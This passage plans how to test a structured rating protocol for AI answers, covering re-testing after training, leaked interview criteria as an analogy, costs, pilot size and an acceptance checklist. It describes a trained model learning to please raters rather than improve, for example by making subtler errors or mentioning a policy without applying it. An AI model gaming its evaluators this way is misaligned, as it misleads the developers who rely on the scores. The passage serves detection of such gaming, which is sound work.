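To repeat the test after training, the developer needs new answers from the trained model, because it may have learned to make errors that are harder to see than the ones a person planted in the original test. Experts should check a sample of the new answers carefully without seeing the raters' scores. Suppose raters approved 60% of answers before training and 85% afterwards, while the experts found 62% correct before and 64% afterwards. Most of the apparent improvement would come from the model getting better at satisfying raters. The developer should also keep the experts' checks, and perhaps some rubric items, out of training so that the model can't adapt to them.

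### Leaked questions and faked answers

Employers face a milder version of this problem. A structured interview asks every applicant the same questions, so a leaked list helps later applicants more than it would in an unstructured interview. They can rehearse answers or invent experiences that fit the top of the rating scale.

Employers sometimes disclose part of the scoring on purpose. Levashina and colleagues discuss telling applicants what the interviewer will assess, which they call "interview transparency", as a possible new component of structure. Only 5% of the interviews in their review had it. Transparency can help an able applicant choose a relevant example, but a dishonest one also learns from it what to make up. Theorists disagree about how faking affects validity, so a developer can't use this research to predict how much damage to expect from a model that knows its rubric.

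Knowing the criteria does no harm if the only way to meet them is to have the quality they measure. A model trained to get arithmetic right, for example, will have to do the arithmetic. Knowing the criteria does harm when there is an easier way to meet them, such as mentioning a policy without applying it. An employer can respond to leaks by changing the questions and asking for details that a former colleague could confirm. A developer can similarly use new prompts and check facts against sources, but should expect to do this more often than an employer would.

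### What the test costs

The full test needs 5,800 judgments, with about 725 in each cell and as many correct answers as wrong ones. If a free rating takes 1.9 minutes and a structured one 4.7, the typical times for the lawyers' preferences and rubric scores, the rating would take about 320 hours and cost around $6,400 at $20 an hour. Experts cost far more. Yang and colleagues valued the time behind their 3,069 judgments at about $48,500, or $16 each, and at that rate the full test would cost about $92,000. Writing and checking the answers costs extra, as does the optional group that gets only a warning.

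A small pilot can show whether the full test is worth running. If structured raters really catch 62% of assertively worded errors and free raters catch 40%, about 80 independent judgments per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot must also include correct answers, to check for false alarms. It can't show whether structure reduces the effect of wording, because that requires plainly worded answers too.

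The developer should also compare structured ratings with the free ratings that the same money could buy. By the lawyers' timings, one structured rating takes as long as two and a half free ones. Averaging those free ratings would reduce random error, though not shared bias, so the structured protocol has to produce more valid ratings than the average to justify its cost.

### A short acceptance checklist

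Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how large an improvement it needs and how many false alarms it can tolerate. It can then accept the protocol if:

- raters catch more errors and d′ rises
- assertive wording hides fewer errors than it does under free rating, by more than chance would explain
- false alarms stay below the limit for both wordings
- raters also catch omissions and other errors that the rubric's author didn't know about
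- the protocol beats both a simple warning and free ratings that take the same total time
- after training, experts find that the answers have improved about as much as the scores suggest.

A protocol that fails only the last check may still be useful for comparing models that haven't been trained on its scores. The developer shouldn't use its scores for training until the developer knows what the model was exploiting.
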